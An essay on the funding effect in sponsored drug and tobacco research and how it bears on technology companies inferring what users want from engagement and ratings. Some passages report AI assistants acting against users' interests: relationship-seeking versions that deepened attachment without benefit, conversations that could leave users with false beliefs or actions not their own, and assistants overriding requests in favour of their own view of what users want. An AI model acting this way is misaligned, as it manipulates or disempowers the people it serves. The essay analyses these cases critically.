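# The Funding Effect in Industry-Sponsored Research and What It Implies for Companies That Study Their Own Users

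## What the funding effect is, and how companies infer what users want

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that favour the sponsor more often than comparable independent studies do. Social scientists noticed it in the mid-1980s, when they compared drug studies funded by private companies with related studies funded by nonprofit organisations or government agencies and found that the outcomes varied with the source of funding. Researchers have since reported it in studies of tobacco and toxic chemicals. Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of environmental policy at Tufts University who did much to establish the term, asked in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (2010) whether the source of funding can account for the difference in outcome among similar studies.

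Technology companies constantly study their own users, and outsiders see little of this research. The companies run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and compare their behaviour. They also measure engagement (how much people use the product, in clicks, time spent or return visits) and ask for ratings. Working out what people want from what they say, choose, click, rate or later regret is called preference inference. It is self-serving preference inference when the people doing it favour, knowingly or not, the conclusion that benefits them. Medicine has decades of data on researchers reaching the conclusions their sponsors would like, so it is the obvious place to look for how often, and how, a company might misjudge its users.

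### Conflict of interest, bias and fraud

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as profit, could distort judgement about a primary one, such as finding the truth. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter written for American medicine, treats the conflict as a risk that exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. Krimsky gives the example of a judge who is about to send a convict to a private prison in which the judge owns a stake. The judge has a conflict even if the sentence is fair. The National Academies add that most secondary interests are legitimate, that even small gifts may influence decisions, and that people can be influenced without knowing it. Outsiders can rarely establish a researcher's motives, so saying "I would never let money influence me" does not remove the conflict.

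Bias is a systematic tilt in the results, and it can occur without dishonesty. Fraud is much narrower. JD Supra's *Report on Research Compliance* (October 2024) notes that US federal rules on research misconduct cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and exclude "honest error or differences of opinion". Choosing a weak rival to test against, or stopping a study after two weeks, is not among these offences. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle writes in Food Politics' *Industry-funded research #4* that the sponsor's influence appears in how researchers frame the question or interpret the results, and that the scientific conduct of sponsored studies is not usually the issue.

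A funding effect can arise without bias. Drug companies put compounds through a long development process before clinical trials, and if that process screens out the ineffective ones, company trials should succeed more often. *The Funding Effect* (2013) credits this point to Krimsky. His paper *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) calls the effect a symptom with several possible causes and warns social scientists against treating bias as the default explanation.

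### Measuring it

Researchers usually measure the funding effect by collecting the trials in one area of medicine, sorting them by who paid, and counting how many in each group favored the product. Sismondo points out in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* that researchers often describe this as a medical study, with industry money as the treatment and the health of the literature as the outcome. Researchers define a favorable result differently. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* counts a trial as positive when it reaches its primary endpoint (the main outcome used to judge its success) or confirms its hypothesis. Other researchers grade the written conclusions, which can be more favorable than the data.

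Two statistics express the gap, and readers often confuse them. *Randomised trials in context* summarises a comparison by Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl of 546 registered drug trials, in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials had a favourable outcome, compared with 50% of government-sponsored trials.

- The relative risk (or risk ratio) divides one percentage by the other: 85/50 = 1.7. Favourable outcomes were 1.7 times as frequent, or 70% more frequent.
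- The odds ratio divides the odds. Industry's odds are 85 to 15, about 5.7; the government's are 50 to 50, or 1. The odds ratio is therefore about 5.7.

Both figures are correct, and a value of 1 on either scale means no difference. But the odds ratio of 5.7 does not mean "5.7 times as often", since 5.7 times 50% is 285%. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, warn that the two measures diverge when the event is common, say above 20%, and that mistaking an odds ratio for a relative risk then exaggerates the effect. Favourable results are nearly always that common, so the warning applies to almost everything written about the funding effect. A Cochrane review that pooled many such comparisons found favourable efficacy results 27% more often in sponsored studies, which is a relative risk of 1.27.

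Neither number isolates the influence of money, because companies and governments pay for different kinds of trials and a raw count doesn't adjust for that difference. The numbers also can't be used to judge a particular study. Krimsky says in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science* that the effect holds "on a population scale".

### Four kinds of evidence about what users want

Success is fairly well defined in a drug trial, but less so for a company trying to learn what its users want. The company has four kinds of evidence, which can conflict: what users say they want in requests, settings and surveys; what they choose; how satisfied they say they are; and how they fare later, including whether they regret what they did.

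Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use the example of a party to show why it is hard to infer what people want from what they choose. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl held salad, the host could refill it without hesitating.

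Their formal model gives a user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and counts the reflective side's preferences as the real ones. (That is a philosophical choice, and somebody could reasonably contest it.) After each post or video, the reflective side still wants more with probability *q*. While it does, an item is worth *v* on average; afterwards, items are worth nothing to it. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability *p* an item hooks the impulsive side, and the user takes the next one without deciding anything. On average the user gets 1/(1−*q*) wanted items and then sits through *p*/(1−*p*) unwanted ones before leaving. So:

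session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

net benefit = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *W* × *p*/(1−*p*)

As a made-up example, let *q* be 0.9, *v* 1.3 and *W* 1. If half the items hook the user, a session averages 11 items and the net benefit is 2. If two thirds do, the session grows to 12 items and the benefit falls to 1. If 80% do, the session would average 14 items with a benefit of −1, so the reflective side, which anticipates this, stops visiting. The company therefore sees usage rise until the user quits, even though the benefit is falling.

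Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. It misjudges what they want because it treats their behaviour as their preference. So an error that increases profit does not by itself show that the profit motive caused it. Krimsky urges the same caution about drug trials.

Satisfaction ratings can also mislead because they change with continued use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an AI model that ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. Participants talked to the AI every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the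 difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet sadness at parting from the AI grew over the month, and participants with the warmer versions became keener to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health, and they did not find the warmer versions any more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind that developers typically use to train AI models, overestimate how far people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

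Users' ratings can also conflict with what they later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. The study covered conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects got thumbs-up ratings above the baseline. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

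### When an assistant overrides a request

AI assistants face this problem as well as product managers, because an assistant can do something other than what the user asks. For example, if a student asks for the answer to an exercise, the assistant might give hints instead, on the ground that the student "really wants" to learn. The assistant may be right, since the evidence above includes many people who chose, and approved of, things that did them no good. An assistant that took every request at face value would sometimes provide such things.

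But the request is the only evidence that users supply in their own words about what they want on this occasion. The company gathers the rest, decides which questions to ask and when to stop asking, and interprets the answers. When an assistant overrides a request, it ranks the company's evidence above the user's. If the company's account of its users is biased towards what is profitable, the assistant brings that bias into every conversation where the issue comes up, and the account already includes an explanation for why users object. Sharma and colleagues hold that an AI which substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering that person, however good its intentions. I don't think this rules out ever looking past a request, but it does raise the standard of proof for doing so.

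### An invented example: the offer to continue

Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant for two weeks. One only answers the question, while the other also ends every reply with an offer to expand a point, draft the next part, or look up something related. Users who get the offers send more messages and give slightly more thumbs-up ratings. The company concludes that users prefer the offers and makes them standard, and both usage and revenue rise.

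Each part of a drug trial has a counterpart here.

| Part of a drug trial | In the company's test | A choice that favours the company |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator: what the product is tested against | The old version, with no offers | Leaving out a version that offers only when something useful remains to be done |
| Endpoint: the outcome that decides success | Messages sent and thumbs-up ratings | Leaving out whether people finished their task, or would switch the offers off |
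| Length | Two weeks | Stopping before the novelty fades or the annoyance builds |
| Decision to publish | A post announcing the result | Keeping quiet about earlier tests that went the other way |

Sponsors make choices like these in both medicine and technology research. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reviewed 157 trials of biologic drugs and found that those with industry funding were significantly more likely to compare the drug with a placebo or with nothing. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe a Twitter study of crowd-written fact-checks. The study measured how much engagement with a misleading post fell after a fact-check appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. The effect would have looked very different if measured over the post's whole life.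 Bak-Coleman and colleagues also note that a platform can try out designs in private, so even a study whose plan it declares in advance may use a design chosen from several it has already tested.

The comparison with a drug maker is inexact in one way that makes the company's problem worse. A drug maker cannot use its sales figures as proof that patients got better, but in the continue-offer test, the company uses the number of messages as evidence of what users prefer, and messages are also more or less what it sells. More messages might mean that people welcomed the offers, but they might equally mean that people said yes out of politeness, or that the assistant had begun to hold back part of each answer for the next turn.

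### How far a favourable finding should move belief

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to think about how much to believe the company, by comparing how likely its report would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any company.

Start undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that users really do want the offers. An independent team would report a favourable finding with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. After such a report, the probability becomes

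(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

Now let the company do the study. It would report a favourable finding with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The same report now gives

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The company's report still counts for something. It just counts for much less, because it was likely to appear either way.

A figure of 0.6 for a false claim doesn't imply fraud. Suppose the company runs four separate studies, each as sound as the independent team's, and announces a success if any one of them succeeds. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, even if every number in the announcement is genuine.

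By the same arithmetic, a finding against the sponsor's interest deserves extra weight. If this company reported that users did *not* want the offers, the probability that they do would drop from 0.5 to about 0.11, whereas the same report from the independent team would lower it only to 0.20.

The innocent explanation of the funding effect, that companies test only their better products, raises the starting probability. If that probability is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the company's favourable report raises it to about 0.79, nearly as high as a favourable independent report would raise it from 0.5. For drugs, this is a serious reply to the sceptics, at least where the screening selects for drugs that work. A software company screens its features too, but if it keeps the ones that raised usage in earlier tests, it is selecting for higher usage, which doesn't show whether anyone wanted the features.

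## Drug trials that favour the company that paid for them

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers comparing sponsored with other studies of drugs and medical devices. It is the source of the relative risk of 1.27 for favourable efficacy results mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). Sponsored studies also had favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, these ratios would mean favourable results in about 64% of the sponsored studies and favourable conclusions in 67%.

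Some of the conclusions went further than the data. In the six papers with data on this, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of independent studies did, with a relative risk of 0.83. The review provides very little evidence about harms, because only four papers covered them and the confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93.

Lundh and colleagues also looked for signs of poor technique, using the standard checklist for medical trials, known as a risk-of-bias assessment. It covers whether the researchers assigned patients at random, whether anyone could foresee the assignment, whether patients and doctors were prevented from knowing who got which treatment (blinding), how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers left out some of the outcomes they had measured. Sponsored and independent studies did about equally well on most of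 these, but sponsored studies were more likely to have adequate blinding (relative risk 1.25). The checklist therefore doesn't detect whatever produces the gap.

The Cochrane review infers an industry bias and states that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. The data can't fully support that causal claim, because companies might get more favourable results simply by testing better drugs.

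### The same two drugs under different sponsors

Tamar Oostrom, an economist at Ohio State University, found a way round this problem. Parties with different financial interests often test the same two drugs against each other. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) gives the example of Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993, and Prozac, Eli Lilly's bestseller. Effexor came out ahead of Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded solely by Wyeth, and in one of the three with other funding. All seventeen trials were randomised and double-blind.

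With only three trials, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in eight. Oostrom therefore collected every available double-blind trial of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics, using two large earlier reviews to find them. The main analysis covers 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (an arm is a group of patients who get the same treatment). A drug counts as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial, supplied the data, or had ties to an author.

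Paroxetine, another antidepressant, shows how the calculation works. In trials with a sponsor behind paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the two advantages, or 14 points. To combine all the pairs, Oostrom estimates

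*y* = α + β × *Sponsor* + γ*X* + *G* + ε

Here *y* is how well a drug did relative to the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial, and *Sponsor* is 1 if the drug had a sponsor in that trial and 0 if not. *X* covers the rating scale and the period of publication, and ε is noise. *G* gives each drug a separate baseline for each treatment it was tested against, so β reflects only differences between trials of the same drug against the same treatment.

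This comparison answers the objection about better drugs. If Effexor is superior to Prozac, it is superior in all seventeen trials, including those that Wyeth didn't pay for, so its quality can't explain why the results differ by sponsor. Neither can the choice of a weak rival drug. Oostrom finds that companies do test better drugs and choose worse rivals, so raw counts like the Cochrane review's mix the effects of these choices with any other effects of sponsorship.

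With both removed, a drug still looked 0.17 standard deviations better when it had a sponsor, about half the average gap of 0.35 between treatments in the sample. The standard deviation here describes the spread of results across trial arms, so the figure isn't comparable with the usual effect sizes for patients. Sponsorship raised a drug's chance of a statistically significant win by 10 percentage points, compared with an average of 24%, and its chance of ranking first in the trial by 28 points, compared with an average of 39%.

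The effect was larger in drug pairs where every trial had industry funding (0.25) than in pairs that included independent trials (0.16). That fits a financial explanation, since rival companies want opposite results, while an independent team has no stake in either drug.

Some of the checks weaken the finding but do not overturn it. Companies tend to test their drugs earlier than others do, and a drug that was approved partly by luck will look worse in later trials. Restricting the sample to trials after approval, to account for this, lowers the estimate by 15%. Giving larger trials more weight lowers it from 0.17 to 0.10. The estimate for antipsychotics alone is 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero, so most of the evidence comes from antidepressants.

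Oostrom then asks how much of the effect is due to unpublished trials. Including the 77 unpublished trials in the data reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%, but many more must be missing. The sample held results for only 23%, or about one in four, of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each unpublished trial in the sample represents four, the effect falls by about 50%. If every trial in the sample, published or not, represents four, and all the missing ones resemble the unpublished ones, it falls by about 90%.

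The 20% figure comes from actual trials. The larger figures depend on assumptions about the missing trials, and Oostrom calls that calculation back-of-the-envelope. Recorded differences between the trials, such as dose, length and patients, explained only about 4% of the effect, but the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so trial design could still explain a sizeable share.

### Estimates from the rest of medicine

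Psychiatric drugs could be a special case, because doctors judge their success on subjective rating scales. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) covered 2,725 trials from across medicine, grouped into 264 meta-analyses. Each meta-analysis pools trials of one question, so the trials within it are fairly alike. The study found a much smaller funding effect than Oostrom did. It divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in the others, so a value below 1 means the commercial trials showed the treatment in a better light. The overall value was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, so there may be no effect.

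The result changed when they separated the studies by what each had examined. The ratio was 1.06 in studies that examined only whether a trial had commercial money, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in those that examined whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial. If independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of relapse by 20%, an odds ratio of 0.80, trials open to the funder's influence would report about 0.70, a cut of 30%. A larger project called COMFIT has assembled 4,936 trials for the same purpose. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from about a fifth of the data.

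These modest figures are more compatible with the Cochrane review than they look. Cochrane's headline ratios are based on how many trials had favourable results, whereas Nejstgaard and colleagues measure the size of the effect, and a slightly larger effect can produce a favourable result in many trials that would otherwise have fallen just short. The figures may differ from Oostrom's result because of who funded the trials. A study that records only whether a trial had commercial funding may group trials funded by a drug's maker with trials funded by its competitor, and their opposing biases would partly cancel out.

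Like older studies, newer ones find positive results more often in industry-funded trials, but their samples are small. In 2026, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* reported positive primary outcomes in 46.9% of industry-funded hand-surgery trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the relative risk of 1.26 is almost exactly Cochrane's figure, so the study is better read as too small to be conclusive, not as evidence of no effect. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* (2025) followed 50 trials and found positive results in 10 of 15 industry trials and 15 of 35 investigator-initiated trials, a difference that could also be due to chance.

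Payments to the researchers may matter separately from who funds the trial. Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cite a study of 190 trials in which the odds of a positive outcome were 3.23 times as high when investigators had financial ties. Adjusting for the trial's own funding left the ratio about the same, at 3.57. (Both figures are odds ratios, not relative risks.)

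### Antipsychotics that beat one another

The best source on what goes on inside a trial is *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006), a review of trials that directly compared newer antipsychotics, the drugs that largely replaced the older treatments for schizophrenia. The reviewers took the abstracts of 30 company-sponsored trials, replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and removed the doses. Two physicians who didn't know the sponsors then rated which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30, it was the sponsor's drug.

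The physicians' scale had no option for a tie. An abstract that described the drugs as about equal but dwelt on minor advantages of one was counted as favouring that one, so some of the 27 wins are slight. Even so, unbiased reports of near-ties should sometimes favour the sponsor's drug and sometimes its competitor. For five pairs of drugs, each maker had sponsored trials against the other, and the favoured drug tended to change with the sponsor. Of the 21 reports on these pairs, 18 favoured the sponsor's drug.

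The three claims in the title can't all fit one ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies and found that olanzapine did better than risperidone, and both did better than quetiapine. So the drugs do differ, and some of the companies were right about their own product.

Two of the authors, who knew which company had sponsored each trial, also read the full reports for features that could have tilted the results, and found many, most of them subtle. They stress that nobody has proved that any of these features changed an outcome. Proving that would require repeating the trial without the suspect feature.

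The review of biologic drugs in the previous section found that industry-funded trials more often used a placebo or no treatment as the comparator. When a trial uses a rival drug instead, the choice of dose can also favour the sponsor. A dose that is too low makes the rival look less effective, and one that is too high makes its side effects look worse. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses added movement disorders without adding benefit. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials. Competitors consistently used more, and several trials allowed up to 12 mg. One trial of ziprasidone against risperidone excluded the 4 mg dose. By contrast, trials often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.

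Publicly funded trials can also use unequal doses. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* describes complaints about dosing in CATIE, a publicly funded comparison of antipsychotics in which the average dose of ziprasidone was 30% below the equivalent of the olanzapine dose. Oostrom found no reliable difference in dosage between sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs, though the comparison mostly covered antidepressants. Unequal dosing is a plausible cause of the antipsychotic results, but how much it contributed is unknown.

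The length of a trial can bias its result. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone or clozapine in steps, while patients can start olanzapine at a full dose, so in a trial of a few weeks, patients on risperidone or clozapine spend much of the time below a full dose. Heres and colleagues cite eleven reports in connection with dose schedules that might have biased the result. Longer trials can mislead too. The design of the 52-week ziprasidone trial just mentioned raised the problem of carrying only the patients who had already responded into the later phase. Average improvement at the end then describes only people the drug was already helping. Short duration has little support as a general explanation, though, because sponsored trials in Oostrom's data were no shorter than others of the same pair of drugs.

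**Endpoint.** Heres and colleagues question trials that measure weight gain when the sponsor's drug already has a good record on weight and the rival a bad one. One of their examples compares the long-term weight effects of aripiprazole and olanzapine, which is very likely to cause weight gain. They also cite that trial as an example of high methodological standards, which is consistent with their criticism because a trial can be rigorous even when its result is predictable.

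The threshold for success matters as much as the outcome. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. In two of the trials, a drug could pass with just over 60% of the existing drug's effect. A company could then describe the two drugs as equivalent even though the new one might be more than a third less effective.

### The trials that journals never printed

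Doctors see only published trials, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees nearly all trials. A company seeking approval for a new drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the agency. The FDA also receives the plans before the trials begin, so it knows what each trial originally set out to measure. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used these files to check the journals' record on 12 antidepressants tested in 12,564 patients.

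The FDA had records of 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials but only 14 of the 36 with negative or questionable results, and 11 of those 14 articles presented the result as positive. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 of them, or 94%, presented as positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 positive. Medical Xpress reports that the 33 negative or questionable trials that went unpublished or were presented as positive had involved 5,212 patients.

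Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis under the same title for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The table compares the two groups. Effect size is the difference between patients' scores on the drug and on placebo, measured in standard deviations.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported as negative | 11% | 47% |
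| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The 11% is 4 of 37; the later paper classifies one trial differently from the 2008 count. Selective publication made the older drugs look about a third more effective than they were, and made the newer ones look about a fifth more effective. The improvement followed new rules on registering trials and reporting their results.

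The average for the newer drugs combines very different results. For levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the journal articles matched the FDA's files on every trial. Vilazodone had seven trials, two positive and five negative, and journals published both positive trials and none of the negative ones. Its effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files. That inflation nearly disappears if the calculation includes only the doses that the FDA clearly approved. But the agency chooses those doses partly because they did well in trials, so limiting the calculation to them leaves out many of the failures.

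Hróbjartsson and colleagues conclude that negative results go unpublished mainly because investigators or sponsors never submit them. Journal editors and reviewers can also be biased towards positive results.

Some results are also published more than once. Heres and colleagues found several conference posters on the same trial, each with a different first author, and later articles that didn't mention the original trial. Readers could easily take these publications for independent confirmation.

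### Wording the result

Two trials of desvenlafaxine, another of the four newer drugs, failed on the outcome specified in advance. The company's results appeared in a single article that pooled the two trials and used a different statistical method for patients who had dropped out. The abstract featured the pooled result, which was statistically significant, while the separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using the original method, the effect was 0.10, with an interval that included zero. The article could therefore mislead readers even if every number in it was accurate.

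An analysis of a drug trial can fill in missing data with each patient's last score, or it can use only the patients who were still being observed. Heres and colleagues cite a trial of sertindole against risperidone as a case where the first method may show no difference, and the report then presents the second method's result in detail as a significant finding. Another abstract gave the significance level for movement disorders, on which the sponsor's drug did better, but left it out for the side effects on which it did worse.

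Methodologists call favourable wording of weak results "spin", and it is less clear than such cases suggest that sponsors use it more than other researchers. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials*, published in 2026, found at least one instance in 22 of 23 industry-funded hip and knee studies, but also in 16 of 21 non-profit ones. It cites a meta-analysis by Chiu and colleagues in which spin was not clearly more common in industry-sponsored work, with a relative risk of 1.08 (0.87 to 1.34). Researchers with no sponsor also want their results to matter. Cochrane's finding that sponsored studies' conclusions agree less well with their results rests on six papers, so wording is probably a smaller part of the funding effect than the most striking examples suggest.

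### The defence of industry trials

Heres and colleagues list several strengths of industry trials: central randomisation, careful data management, regular audits and researchers who know the drug well. The nine independent trials in their review had between 9 and 113 patients per group, often too few to detect a difference. Companies can also be better at posting results. Hróbjartsson and colleagues report that, of 326 trials with protocols approved in 2012, 84% of the industry-sponsored ones posted results in a registry, compared with 16% of the investigator-sponsored ones. The natural conclusion is that a reviewer should judge the trial rather than the funder, as the title of *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* states.

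That is a reasonable rule for assessing how well someone ran a trial, but it doesn't answer the funding effect, because the Cochrane review found that the gap remained even though the industry-funded trials were of equal or better technical quality. Good blinding doesn't correct an unfair dose of a rival drug, and careful auditing of one trial doesn't reveal the other four that went unpublished. The same article summarises a survey by Hughes and colleagues of trials in three major journals, which found that industry-funded trials were more often blinded but also more often used placebo comparators.

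Regulators provide a second check, and Turner's work shows that the FDA saw the failed antidepressant trials and recorded them as failures. But doctors prescribe largely based on what they read, and the agency's scrutiny did not stop companies from giving journals a much more favourable selection. Companies also run many trials after approval, partly to sell the drug. Oostrom quotes Merck's chief scientist, who described a trial of the painkiller Vioxx as one of several "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

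The most serious objection to a simple reading of the Cochrane figures is that companies back promising drugs. Oostrom confirms that they do. This explains part of the raw gap, but not the gap that remains between trials of the same two drugs, and it can't explain how two antipsychotics each beat the other in their own makers' trials. There is also an ethical rule, which Heres and colleagues call the uncertainty principle, that doctors should enrol a patient in a trial only when there is substantial doubt about which treatment is better. If a company defends its success rate by saying it knew its drug would win, that defence is hard to reconcile with the rule, at least when the comparator is a drug that works.

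Oostrom's design does not rule out a subtler version of the defence. The maker may know best how to use its own drug, by choosing suitable patients or managing side effects, so the drug really does work better in its own trials. If so, the benefit should also appear in the company's unpublished trials, and adding them should barely change the gap. But the gap shrinks by a fifth when Oostrom adds the unpublished trials that could be found. Without the trials that are still missing, nobody can say how much of the remaining four fifths is due to the maker's skill.

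## Tobacco and food companies: choosing the question and keeping the answer

A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a new drug, and a regulator reviews the results. Cigarette and soft-drink makers faced no such rule for most of the twentieth century, so they could decide whether to study a health question, which version of it to ask, and who outside the company would learn the answer.

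In one respect, the research that tobacco and food companies paid for gives a cleaner test of the funding effect than drug trials do. Drug companies can say that their trials succeed because they test better drugs. But two reviewers who ask whether secondhand smoke causes disease are studying the same exposure and have mostly the same studies to read. If their answers vary with who pays them, product quality can't be the reason.

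### Reviews of passive smoking

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared reviews by authors with and without ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 106 reviews they collected, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. These included 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with industry ties (94%) and 10 of the 75 other reviews (13%).

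Barnes and Bero found that industry ties predicted a review's conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5), and that its quality, topic, year and peer-review status did not. On the raw counts, authors with ties found no harm only about 7 times as often as authors without them. That is still far more than the Cochrane review's ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions about drugs and devices.

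The comparison can't show that money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence. Some scientists did doubt it, since ten reviews by authors without ties also found no harm. The risk was small enough to leave room for disagreement. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* cites a large European study in which non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer. Bero also accepts that some of the industry's criticisms of a 1992 US government risk assessment were valid, and that the agency improved its report in response.

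Some of the doubt was honest, but the companies paid for much more. Bero quotes notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London that describe a Philip Morris plan to use teams of scientists around the world, organised partly by American lawyers, "to keep the controversy alive". Law firms that represented tobacco companies also funded research directly, and their lawyers chose the projects. These included work on genetic factors in lung disease and on how stress and low-protein diets affect health. Such studies can be sound, but *The Science for Profit Model*, a 2021 analysis of how corporations influence science, calls their outcomes "safe" for the funder because the choice of topic guarantees that they won't implicate the product.

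The industry also tried to change what counts as evidence. Martin McKee, a professor of public health in London, described one attempt in a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023). Tobacco companies secretly funded epidemiologists, who often didn't know where the money came from, and got them to agree to a code of good practice that advised discounting any relative risk below 2. Studies of passive smoking at the time typically found about 1.3. (The same rule would dismiss the funding effect in drug trials.)

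Philip Morris withheld some of its research findings. In 1970 it bought a German testing institute through a Swiss company to conceal its involvement. McKee and colleagues later found records of more than 800 studies of sidestream smoke, the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette, that the institute had carried out between 1981 and 1989. Over 95% of the institute's work was for Philip Morris or the Swiss company, yet only 16% of its 53 publications mentioned tobacco or related terms. More than 100 animal studies showing that sidestream smoke was often more toxic than what smokers inhale were never published. McKee therefore calls it "very naïve" to judge a paper by its methods and ignore who paid for it, in direct reply to those who would judge drug trials that way.

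The pattern has continued with newer products. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those the tobacco industry funded. Because "potential harm" is a low bar, the first figure doesn't settle how dangerous e-cigarettes are, but the second is harder to explain. UCSF (2019) describes a review of 826 articles on tobacco harm reduction, the policy of steering smokers towards less dangerous nicotine products. Industry support strongly predicted a favourable stance. Among articles with no obvious industry funding, 49% opposed the policy and 41% supported it. When independent authors are split like this, a funder can shift the balance without persuading anyone.

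### What cigarette companies learned about smokers

Tobacco companies studied their customers as closely as they studied cigarette smoke. Lawsuits later forced them to release much of this market research. Outsiders can therefore compare what the companies learned about smokers' wishes with what they told the public, which is not possible for most industries.

In 1977 Imperial Tobacco, the Canadian affiliate of British American Tobacco, commissioned a study of teenage smokers called Project 16. Market researchers interviewed 16- and 17-year-olds who smoked at least five cigarettes a day, and recruited them without revealing that the subject was smoking. According to SourceWatch's *Project 16*, more than half regretted having started and wanted to quit. The report said that they couldn't quit any more easily than adults and that few were likely to quit.

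The same firm wrote a 72-page follow-up for Imperial in 1982. SourceWatch's *Project Plus/Minus* quotes its observation that when young smokers had just enough money for cigarettes or food, "smoking wins every time". *The Tobacco Industry and Youth Smoking*, a submission to the Canadian Senate by the Non-Smokers' Rights Association, a campaign group, summarises the study's findings. Teenagers knew that smoking was dangerous but thought they would avoid the danger by not becoming addicted. Many wanted to quit before they had finished high school. Imperial therefore had a written report showing that teenagers decided to start smoking because they misjudged their own risk of addiction.

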